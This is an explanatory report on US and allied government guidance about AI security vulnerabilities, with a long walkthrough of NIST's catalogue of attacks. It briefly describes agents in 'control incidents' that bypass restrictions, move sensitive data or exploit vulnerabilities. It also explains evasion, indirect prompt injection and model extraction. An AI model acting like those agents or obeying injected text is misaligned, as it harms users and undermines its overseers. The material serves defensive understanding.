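# Government guidance on cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems

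## What AI vulnerabilities are and why agencies publish guidance on them

An AI vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make an AI system leak data, give wrong results, stop working or act without permission. Cybersecurity and standards agencies in several countries publish guidance on how attackers exploit these weaknesses, how developers can train and deploy AI more safely, and what can go wrong when a company builds AI into other software, including the software that runs power grids and waterworks. Most of this guidance is voluntary. In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued a memorandum directing four parts of the US government to publish such guidance. President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, but the agencies kept publishing guidance.

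### What there is to attack

An AI system is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training program has adjusted over many examples until the outputs come close enough to what the developers want. The model can't do anything without computers to run on and a program that feeds it inputs and uses its outputs. It often also needs a store of documents to search or software tools to operate. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum, calls all these layers together the "AI technology stack". The stack includes chips, servers and cloud services, the pipelines that collect and label data, the models, the security measures around them, and the applications that use them.

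Attackers can start at any layer of an AI system. Much of the system is ordinary computing with the usual flaws, and an unpatched server is as dangerous running a language model as running a payroll program. The model is different because no programmer wrote its behaviour line by line, so when it goes wrong there is usually no faulty line to correct. Developers can retrain it or put filters around it, but either may make the fault rarer without removing it.

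Security specialists judge a system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose a bank runs two AI systems, a model that scores payments for signs of fraud and a language model that helps staff answer customers' emails. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the bank's secrets, including the customer records in the training data (models can memorise some of what they train on), the emails the assistant handles, and the models' weights, which a thief could run on their own machines. Availability means that both systems respond when the bank needs them. If someone floods the fraud model with junk requests and each payment then takes a minute to score, the model is in practice unavailable.

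Integrity means that nobody has tampered with a system or its data, and it is harder to check for an AI model than for an ordinary file. Engineers check a file by computing a short fingerprint from its contents, which changes if even one character changes. A model can pass that test and still be corrupt, because if somebody tampered with the training data, the weights were damaged from the start and the fingerprint matches the damaged model.

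The guidance repeatedly describes evasion, data poisoning and prompt injection. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model makes an error. For example, a fraudster might split a transfer into smaller payments until the bank's model scores each one as harmless. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves incorrectly. A fraudster who got enough bad payments recorded as good ones would bias the next model trained on those records in his favour. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in something the model reads, such as a customer's email telling the assistant to forward the last ten statements to a new address.

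The remaining kind is theft, which can target data or the model. A thief may copy the weights from a server, extract private training data from a model with well-chosen questions, or ask a model many questions and train a copy on the answers. Engineers call this last method distillation, and under NSPM-11 the National Security Agency and three other senior offices are to help willing companies guard against it.

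### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

The phrase "AI threat" can refer to several problems that call for different remedies. An attacker may target an AI system, or may use a model as a tool against a victim who may not own any AI. An AI system can also fail without an attacker. A bank's fraud model may lose accuracy because customers change how they shop, a problem called data drift. An agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little human involvement, may do something its user never wanted.

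Two US publications from the autumn of 2026 show the difference, but they use a new term. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order under which executive agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so an "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent.

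*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), concerns programs in which a language model directs agents through the stages of a break-in. The alert, dated 30 November and sent to subscribers on 1 December, names five of these programs: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, describes them as penetration-testing platforms, which are used to rehearse break-ins, normally with the owner's consent. By November 2026 CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The number of incidents is unclear, and a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected,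 according to Greig.

The headline word "agentic" might lead a reader to file this alert with advice on securing AI agents. It belongs with attacks carried out with AI. CISA states that the frameworks change neither the techniques intruders use nor the vulnerabilities they go after. Intruders gain speed and scale: they can try more organisations, by more routes. The recommended defences are accordingly familiar ones. CISA wants organisations to

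- take systems off the internet where they can, patch the riskiest flaws first, and divide networks so that one break-in does not open everything;
- adopt login methods that resist phishing, and apply least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs;
- keep logs on a separate system, and watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic;
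- rehearse their response, and decide beforehand who may carry out which containment steps.

None of the measures on that list concerns the defender's own models, and even a firm that uses no AI should take them all. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same point in the title of its alert, "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster", to which CISA refers its readers. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that on 1 December the FBI's director promoted a parallel six-step programme called Countershift, whose stated aims are preparation, faster response and simpler reporting.

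The two kinds of attack can overlap. AI systems run on servers, so CISA's advice protects them too. An intruder who slips instructions into the bank's email assistant, and then uses the assistant's access to move further into the network, has both attacked an AI system and used one to attack. The remedy depends on which weakness let the intruder in. A patch fixes a flaw in the server, however sophisticated the tool that found it, but it won't stop a model from following instructions in text it should have treated only as data.

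An AI agent's unintended actions can look like an intrusion in a log file, even when no outsider is involved. On 20 October 2026 the NSA (2026) announced joint guidance on what it calls "SI control incidents", in which agents take significant actions with real effects that the user did not intend. The agency's examples include agents that bypass restrictions to reach unauthorised systems, move sensitive data where it should not go, or find and exploit a vulnerability to gain access. The guidance sets out ten practices for organisations that train and evaluate models, from preparation to recovery.

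The White House's NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to cover both intentional and unintentional degradation, including adversarial attacks and malfunctions. Grouping them seems right for response, since the people who find a misbehaving system seldom know which they have, but it would be a mistake for prevention because they require different defenses. A bank can deal with data drift by measuring its model's accuracy every month and retraining it, but a fraudster watches what the retrained model lets through and adjusts.

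### Who publishes, and with what force

Eight agencies account for most of the guidance that matters here.

| Agency | Country | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | United States | Part of the Department of Homeland Security; protects civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | United States | Signals-intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War; its director oversees the security of national security systems |
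| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | United States | Investigates computer crime and issues warnings drawn from its cases |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | United States | Part of the Department of Commerce; writes technical standards and test methods, and does not regulate |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | United Kingdom | Public-facing part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ |
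| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Australia | Signals-intelligence agency; publishes through its Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Germany | Civilian agency under the interior ministry |
| National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) | France | Civilian-facing agency under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and security |

Two of the American units have changed their names as the vocabulary has changed. The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST's unit for advanced AI was called the AI Safety Institute when Biden signed his memorandum and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

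Agencies often publish guidance together. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on the careful adoption of AI agents, published with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The same few companies sell the same models in all of these countries, and without joint guidance they would face five sets of advice. Several of the publishers are intelligence agencies or belong to one. They probably see attacks that no company sees, but they cannot publish everything they know, so readers sometimes get a recommendation without the case that prompted it. CISA, a civilian agency, provides a mild example when it refers to "numerous" incidents without saying how many.

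Documents from these bodies can be guidance, standards or binding directives, which differ in force. Guidance is advice that organisations can ignore without breaking a rule. A standard is written precisely enough for someone to check whether a product or an organisation meets it, and is usually voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. A binding directive is an order. CISA can issue "binding operational directives" to civilian federal agencies, though not for national security systems. A recent one, Directive 26-04, requires agencies to rank vulnerabilities by how easily attackers can exploit them, whether attackers already do, and what the damage to the agency's work would be, according to GovCon Wire, a trade publication for government contractors.

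In its alert on AI-driven intrusions, CISA recommends Directive 26-04 to organisations generally as a way to decide what to patch first. The directive is mandatory for federal agencies such as the Department of Agriculture, but only advice for other organisations, such as a hospital in Ohio.

This partly explains why governments rely on guidance. CISA has no general power to command private companies, which run much of the critical infrastructure. The government also doesn't own the technology. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of reviews for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that cloud companies built the computers and AI laboratories built the models on which the national security agencies now depend. A government in that position can write conditions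 into its own contracts, but it can mostly only advise on everyone else's. Ordinary buyers also have reason to want the advice, since a regional water company, for example, can't test a frontier model for weaknesses itself.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Section 3.3(h)(ii) includes a few lines calling for published guidance on vulnerabilities. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Most of the memorandum covers other matters, including visas for engineers, the supply of chips, tests of whether models could help someone build a weapon, and military and intelligence uses of AI.

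Biden gave the task to the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA, the FBI, and the NSA acting through its AI Security Center. They were to publish unclassified guidance on three subjects:

1. known cybersecurity vulnerabilities of AI, and known threats;
2. best practices for avoiding, detecting and mitigating these while developers train a model and after they deploy it;
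3. the integration of AI into other software systems.

The work also had to examine the role of AI systems in critical infrastructure and the vulnerabilities they might cause. Biden's wording covers the risk that someone will trick a power company's forecasting model. It also covers the risk that connecting the model to the control room opens a way into equipment that used to be out of reach, even if the model works perfectly.

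The guidance was to be unclassified, so companies, hospitals and foreign governments could read it. NIST was not among the four publishers. Its parent department, Commerce, was among eight bodies that were to prioritise research on the security, robustness and reliability of AI systems, and NIST's AI Safety Institute had a separate assignment to write guidance for developers of the most capable models.

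The order to publish guidance, in section 3.3(h)(ii) of the memorandum, was not very firm. The sentence begins with "Where appropriate", which let each agency judge whether to publish. An agency that published nothing could have said that it did not yet consider publication appropriate. The sentence also sets no deadline, and the omission was almost certainly deliberate, because deadlines appear throughout the same part of the memorandum. The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to issue its guidance for developers, and the NSA had 120 days to build a capability for classified testing of models' offensive cyber skills.

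It is hard to trace any particular document to the memorandum, because agencies had issued advice on the same subjects before October 2024, under powers they already had, and a guide that appeared in 2025 might well have appeared anyway. The passage is still a good description of the field. It covers what the weaknesses are, how to handle them in training and deployment, what happens when AI is built into other software, and what this means for infrastructure such as power and water.

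### What NSPM-11 kept and what it dropped

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which the text does not define. The new memorandum applies to what the White House calls the national security enterprise, which comprises the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that builds or runs national security systems or otherwise has a role in national security.

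Three of its definitions bear directly on vulnerabilities. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones its designers did not intend. AI security means applying appropriate protection across the technology stack, from design through deployment, to ensure confidentiality, integrity and availability.

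Neither reliability nor robustness, as defined here, involves an attacker, so a buyer could wrongly assume that a reliable and robust model resists attack. The bank could test its fraud model on ordinary weeks, then on the Christmas rush and on customers in a country it has never served, and fairly report that the model is reliable and robust. But a fraudster searches for a pattern that the model misses, and good average performance in unusual conditions gives little assurance against such a search. NSPM-11 places this problem under AI security, as a matter of integrity, so a tester who reports only on robustness may never look at it.

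Trump ordered agencies to deliver two products within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The first is a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with implementation guidance that sets baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA's director were to write it in coordination with the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury. The second is a set of standardised methods for testing and evaluating national security AI, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet requirements and continue to meet them. White House officials review drafts of both before publication. The testing methods are to be issued at "appropriate classification levels" and published only where appropriate. The discussion of checkable requirements covers what the agencies delivered.

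The new text keeps much of the 2024 approach. Research on robustness and reliability remains a priority. The NSA's security centre still has a role, now in building partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence and running joint exercises in which testers play the attacker. The new text is firmer in that it sets a date and calls for a baseline and test methods that could be used to check a system.

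NSPM-11 no longer directs agencies to publish unclassified guidance for the public, and it does not mention critical infrastructure. CISA and the FBI no longer have a publishing task, although the Secretary of Homeland Security helps coordinate the baseline practices. Trump addressed critical infrastructure that same month in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which is relevant here mainly because it affects how companies report and patch flaws.

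The administration's reasons for the change had little to do with vulnerability guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and blames it for burdening the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and for leaving the armed forces dependent on single vendors. In his own memorandum, Trump also complains about undue bureaucracy. These arguments concern how fast the military should buy AI and from whom. Neither document objects to agencies telling the public about weaknesses in AI systems, and section 3.3(h)(ii) seems to have ended only because the Biden memorandum as a whole did.

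Observers disagree about how large a break this was. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing rapid adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objecting that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the policy itself. In the reviews by Nguyen and Horowitz, he instead questions the people who will carry it out, because human accountability works only if officials respect institutional checks, and he is not sure that anyone trusts this White House to do so.

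Nguyen is more favourable, and reads the memorandum as an attempt to combine speed with safeguards. He thinks it leaves open who has the authority to set limits on how the government uses AI, and that Congress should settle the question. He writes that Biden routed the testing of frontier models through NIST, a civilian body, on a voluntary basis, whereas Trump has brought testing in-house and made assurance a term of the contract.

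Under the 2024 memorandum, NIST's institute tested models that companies meant to release to the public. According to the text in AGORA, the institute was not responsible for evaluating AI for the government's own national security use, which was left to the agencies that wanted to use it. In-house testing of military systems was therefore not new in June 2026. Unlike the 2024 memorandum, however, NSPM-11 has no counterpart to NIST's civilian testing, and Trump did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce. Testing by the agency that will use a system has advantages, because that agency knows the task and can work with secret data. But if the methods and results are classified, a bank that uses a commercial version of the same model may learn nothing from them.

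The rescission seems to have affected public guidance less than one might expect. The rescinded instruction was weak, and the agencies still had their own powers and reasons to publish. NIST's centre and CISA were among the publishers of the October guidance on control incidents, which came out more than four months after NSPM-11. The NSA urged all organisations that use the technology to adopt its practices, including those outside the national security enterprise. Work on critical infrastructure is more exposed, because the 2024 memorandum required agencies to examine it and NSPM-11 gives no agency that duty.

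## NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI

Biden's memorandum assigned other agencies to describe AI's known vulnerabilities, but NIST had already started doing so. It published the first version of its catalogue of attacks in January 2024, nine months before Biden signed the memorandum. The current version, numbered AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) names and sorts the main attacks on machine-learning systems, describes the defences against them, and explains where those defences fall short. Its title is the name of the research field that studies such attacks and defences. Vassilev, Oprea and their colleagues work at NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and British government institutes that test AI.

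The 2025 edition has a rewritten part on generative AI and a new index that gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Vassilev, the lead author, has said in a presentation that fixed codes should help companies build products that check compliance. NIST planned to update the catalogue every year, but it had not published a 2026 edition by early December. The catalogue's web page still carries a notice from June 2025 of an error in the index, which NIST plans to fix in a later revision. The delay matters more for the material on agents than for the mathematics of evasion, which has not changed since 2025. The 2025 edition gives agents about half a page and describes research on their security as being in its early stages.

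### How the catalogue sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI systems into predictive and generative. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to its input, as a bank's fraud model does. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, as the bank's email assistant does. Many attacks work on both types.

NIST's taxonomy also classifies attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker can access or change. The attacker's goals are the familiar breaches of availability, integrity and confidentiality, except that NIST calls the last "privacy" and includes the secrecy of the model itself. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, where a user tries to get around the owner's limits on the system's output.

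| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After deployment | Integrity | Control of an input |
| Data poisoning | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of some training data |
| Energy-latency attack (inputs that are slow to process) | After deployment | Availability | Ability to query the model |
| Membership inference | After deployment | Privacy | Ability to query the model |
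| Recovery of training data | After deployment | Privacy | Ability to query the model; some methods need its weights |
| Model extraction | After deployment | Privacy | Ability to query the model |
| Indirect prompt injection | After deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | Control of something the model reads |
| Jailbreak | After deployment | Misuse | Ability to query the model |

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system, which is separate from how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues want white-box tests even though these can seem unfair to the defender, since few fraudsters have a copy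 of a bank's model. The tests show how the system holds up against the worst case, and an attacker who does copy the model gains inside knowledge of it.

The catalogue leaves out ordinary break-ins to the servers underneath and failures that nobody caused on purpose, such as data drift.

### Evasion

An evader looks for a small change δ to an input x that does as much damage as possible:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y), with no element of δ larger than ε

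The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct answer, and J for the measure of error that the developers tried to reduce in training by adjusting the weights while keeping the data fixed. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase J. The limit ε is the largest change the attacker will make to any one feature of the input, often chosen so that a person won't notice.

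A linear model shows why this works so well. Suppose the bank's fraud model takes 200 measurements of each payment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and a fixed offset to get a score, and flags the payment if the score is above zero. For simplicity, half the weights are +0.1 and half are −0.1. A fraudulent payment scores 0.5, so the model flags it.

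The fraudster shifts every measurement by 0.03, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, but the 200 shifts together lower it by 0.6, to −0.1. The payment goes through, even though each measurement moved by only 3% of its range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. If a model has n features and its weights have an average size of m, the worst change to the score is ε × m × n. It grows with the number of features even though ε stays the same. With 20 measurements instead of 200, the fraudster's shifts would have taken off only 0.06. (Anyone checking the original should know that it drops the ε at one step; *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restores it.)

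Random errors do far less harm. If a tester randomly shifted each of the 200 measurements up or down by 0.03, most of the shifts would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.04. The model would pass the test but still fail to catch the fraudster.

An attacker can treat a neural network as linear close to a given input, even though the network as a whole is not. In the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a slight change in each feature, and then move every feature by ε in the direction that raises the error. The resulting change to the input is δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the error.

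They first tried the method on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of ordinary images wrong, and 99% after they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range. People could still read the altered digits, because the images are almost pure black and white. On a colour photograph, a shift equal to the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier.

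Their attack works, but their explanation for it has held up less well. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. If so, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region, within which the network's output changes linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lie in different regions, and that the output bends more along the attack's direction than along a random one. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that image models rely on patterns that don't match what people perceive.

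Later attacks are stronger. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of a single large one, and after each step pulls the change back within the limit. Attackers also don't need the model's weights. If a service returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and seeing how the score changes. If it returns only a label, an attacker can start from an input the model already gets wrong and move along the decision boundary towards the input they want. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That is a lot for a fraudster whose account the bank can close, but very few for somebody querying a cloud service. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the real target, where they often work too.

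Real data constrains the attacker more than the example suggests. A fraudster can't change 200 measurements freely, because some depend on each other and the bank computes others from its own records. When researchers applied methods designed for images to network traffic, the methods produced traffic that could not exist, so the researchers had to build the constraints into the search.

Criminals seem to get by with much cruder tricks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 evasion attempts among them, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks for state workforce agencies, some of them using masks or deepfakes.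 Prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get past the company's checks in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. A wig doesn't really fit the formula's limit of ε on the size of a change, so the formula is more useful for deciding what a competent tester should try than for predicting what most thieves will do.

### Attacks on privacy and secrecy

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developers trained the model on it. Learning this can be harmful by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who determines that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

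The simplest method works because training lowers a model's error most on the training examples. The attacker submits the record and notes the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The usual error measure is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.98 gives an error of 0.02 and 0.70 gives 0.36. The attacker then guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below some threshold, such as the average error on training examples.

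This method misjudges easy records, which get a low error whether or not the developers used them. A more careful attacker trains thousands of "shadow" models on similar data, with and without known records, and learns how the answers differ. Vassilev and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Carlini and colleagues, which found that the simple threshold and the thousands of shadow models performed about equally well when the attacker could tolerate few false alarms. Carlini and colleagues' own attack did well with fewer shadow models, by estimating for each record what the answers look like when it is in the training data and when it isn't. Lopez and colleagues have since developed an attack that requires training only one extra model. Vassilev and colleagues give no success rates for any of these attacks, so their report gives a hospital little help in judging its own risk.

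An attacker who doesn't have a training record may try to recover it from the model. Attacks on predictive models often recover only a typical member of a class, such as a face that resembles those in the training data, though researchers have reconstructed actual training examples from the weights of some small networks. Language models are more exposed because they produce text. The attacker feeds the model many opening phrases, collects what it writes, and uses membership inference to pick out the passages it probably memorised. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2021.

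Attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal memorized data just by asking for it. Vassilev and colleagues (2025) cite results in which some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although the models could attach an address to the wrong person. Other researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying a single sentence and letting the model continue from its own output. Attackers can extract more when they already know more, and larger models are more likely to reproduce memorized data exactly.

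Developers can't simply train models not to memorise data. Feldman showed that a model must memorise some of its training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data, and Brown and colleagues constructed tasks that no model can do accurately without memorising. A hospital that wants a model to recognise rare conditions may need it to memorise data about the few patients who had them.

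Model extraction targets the model instead of the data. If the bank's system returns exact scores, a thief can extract the linear fraud model using only algebra. The thief first submits a payment with every measurement at zero, and the score is the offset. The thief then sets one measurement at a time to 1, leaving the rest at zero, and subtracts the offset from each score to get that measurement's weight. This recovers the whole model in 201 queries.

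Neural networks are harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible, and that even building a copy that always gives the same answers is computationally intractable in general. These worst-case results offer limited reassurance, because a thief can make do with a copy that is usually right or with part of the original. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used only queries to recover the final layer of commercial language models, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for each possible next word. They also recovered the width of the internal layers, which the companies had not disclosed. They did not recover the rest of the weights.

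A copy of a model saves an attacker the cost of training one and can also help them evade the original. Researchers evaded the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by training a model to imitate it and studying the imitation. If a bank lets outsiders copy its fraud model, they can use the copy to practice getting past the real one.

### What the defences guarantee and what they cost

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against evasion. During training, developers repeatedly generate attacks on the current version of the model and add them to the training data with the correct answers. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% this way. Training with random noise barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the experiment. The hardened model was still overconfident when an attack fooled it, with an average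 confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers.

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will resist attacks. The 17.9% error rate applies to one attack, and newer attacks are stronger. The defence also multiplies the computation needed for training. If each attack takes ten steps, developers must compute roughly eleven gradients where they would otherwise compute one. Vassilev and colleagues add that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, the error on clean digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, but handwritten digits are an easy case.

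Randomised smoothing can guarantee that small changes to the input won't change the answer. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee holds if that answer wins by a large enough margin. For a model with two possible answers, the answer is safe against any change whose total size is below σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the amount of noise, p is the share of copies that gave the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve.

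In the bank's case, noise with σ = 0.25 would leave about 92% of the copies flagged as fraud, which protects the answer against any change up to a total size of 0.35. The fraudster's 200 shifts of 0.03 have a total size of 0.42 (0.03 × √200), so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Adding more noise doesn't always increase protection, because it also splits the vote. The bank would have to run its model many times for every payment and accept lower accuracy, and some payments would still get no useful guarantee.

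Formal verification, which proves mathematically that no permitted change alters the answer, is even stronger, but it works poorly with large networks and with some of the operations they use.

To protect training data with differential privacy, developers add random noise during training and limit how far any one record can move the weights. The strict form guarantees that including a record makes any given outcome at most e^ε times as likely as without it. (This ε is unrelated to the one in evasion.) With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data can never become more than 73% sure.

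Smaller values of ε protect people better but need more noise, which reduces accuracy. In practice, organisations often choose large values. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. Read as a strict guarantee, that value gives a factor of about 330 million, which guarantees almost nothing. The real protection is probably much better, because the analysis assumes the worst case at every step, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring the actual protection as well. Auditors plant artificial records in the training data and check how well an attacker can detect them.

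Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the data, not the model. To guard against extraction, defenders can limit queries and look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both measures.

### Deploying a model that attackers can fool

Cryptographers can often prove that a code is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has an equivalent proof for the machine-learning methods in wide use. Most defences are empirical, meaning that people adopted them because they seemed to work.

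Many defences later failed. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 other defences by tailoring each attack to the defence. Tramèr also showed that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. For language models, another result shows that if any chance of an unwanted behaviour remains, some prompt will trigger it. That result doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find, and Vassilev and colleagues still think testing is worthwhile because it can make attacks take more effort than most attackers will put in.

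Security also trades off against other things that buyers want. A model tuned only for accuracy tends to be easy to fool, while one hardened against attacks may be less accurate and treat groups of people less fairly. Vassilev and colleagues also list conflicts between privacy and fairness and between robustness and explainability. They recommend measuring these qualities together for each candidate model, which lets a buyer discard any model that another one beats on at least one quality and matches on the rest. Choosing among the remaining models is a matter of judgement, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately give no advice on how much risk to accept.

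A state unemployment office that has to check thousands of identities a day, for example, won't learn from the catalogue whether it may use face recognition. The most useful advice for such an office is in the pages on language models, where Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the system on the assumption that the model will fail. For face checks, that means asking what someone could obtain by fooling the system with a good wig. An office that releases money on a match alone is relying on a defence that no one can vouch for. If it also compares the claim with employers' payroll records, a fraudster who fools the face check still has to pass a second one.

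The office can also make attacks harder by limiting the number of attempts, returning a plain yes or no instead of a score, and hiring testers who know which defences are in place. It should check whether a hardened model rejects more honest claimants from some groups than from others. If a leak of certain records would be unacceptable, the safest course is to leave them out of the training data. When no independent check is possible and a mistake would be grave, letting the model decide alone seems to me hard to justify.

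### MITRE ATLAS

Testers with limited time also need to know which attacks to try first, and many use ATLAS to decide. ATLAS is a public knowledge base run by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that operates research centres for the US government. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. It lists tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them), and links these to case studies. MITRE starts from incidents and demonstrations, whereas NIST's catalogue is based on the research literature.

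ATLAS covers attacks seen in practice as well as techniques shown only in research or exercises. In September 2025, MITRE introduced three grades of evidence to distinguish them (*Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has worked for a real attacker in a real incident. ATLAS then held 66 techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase has since finished a phase of work that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them concerning agents and language models. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and users can filter it by grade.

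*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends combining ATLAS with ATT&CK in one exercise, so that testers practise using stolen passwords as well as attacking the model. ATLAS relies on documented cases, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises it for looking backwards and for not prescribing controls, although it does list mitigations. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) names several attacks that were missing from ATLAS, including property inference, in which an attacker learns a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain condition. NIST's catalogue covers property inference, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that differential privacy has failed to stop it in several studies.

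## The first joint guidelines for developing and deploying AI

NIST and MITRE catalogue attacks and leave most decisions about defence to their readers. Between November 2023 and April 2024, cybersecurity agencies jointly published three practical guides: one for companies that build AI systems, one for people who use them, and one for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own machines. All three are voluntary and predate Biden's memorandum of October 2024.

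### Who wrote the documents, and for whom

CISA and Britain's NCSC led the first document, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, and published it with 21 other agencies in November 2023. The signatories come from 18 countries, including Chile, Nigeria, Japan and Poland. Seventeen companies, universities and institutes contributed, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit at the start of that month, and participants had stressed building security in from the beginning, according to Claire W's NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*.

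The guidelines address "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds an email assistant on a model it rents from an AI laboratory is therefore a provider as well as a customer.

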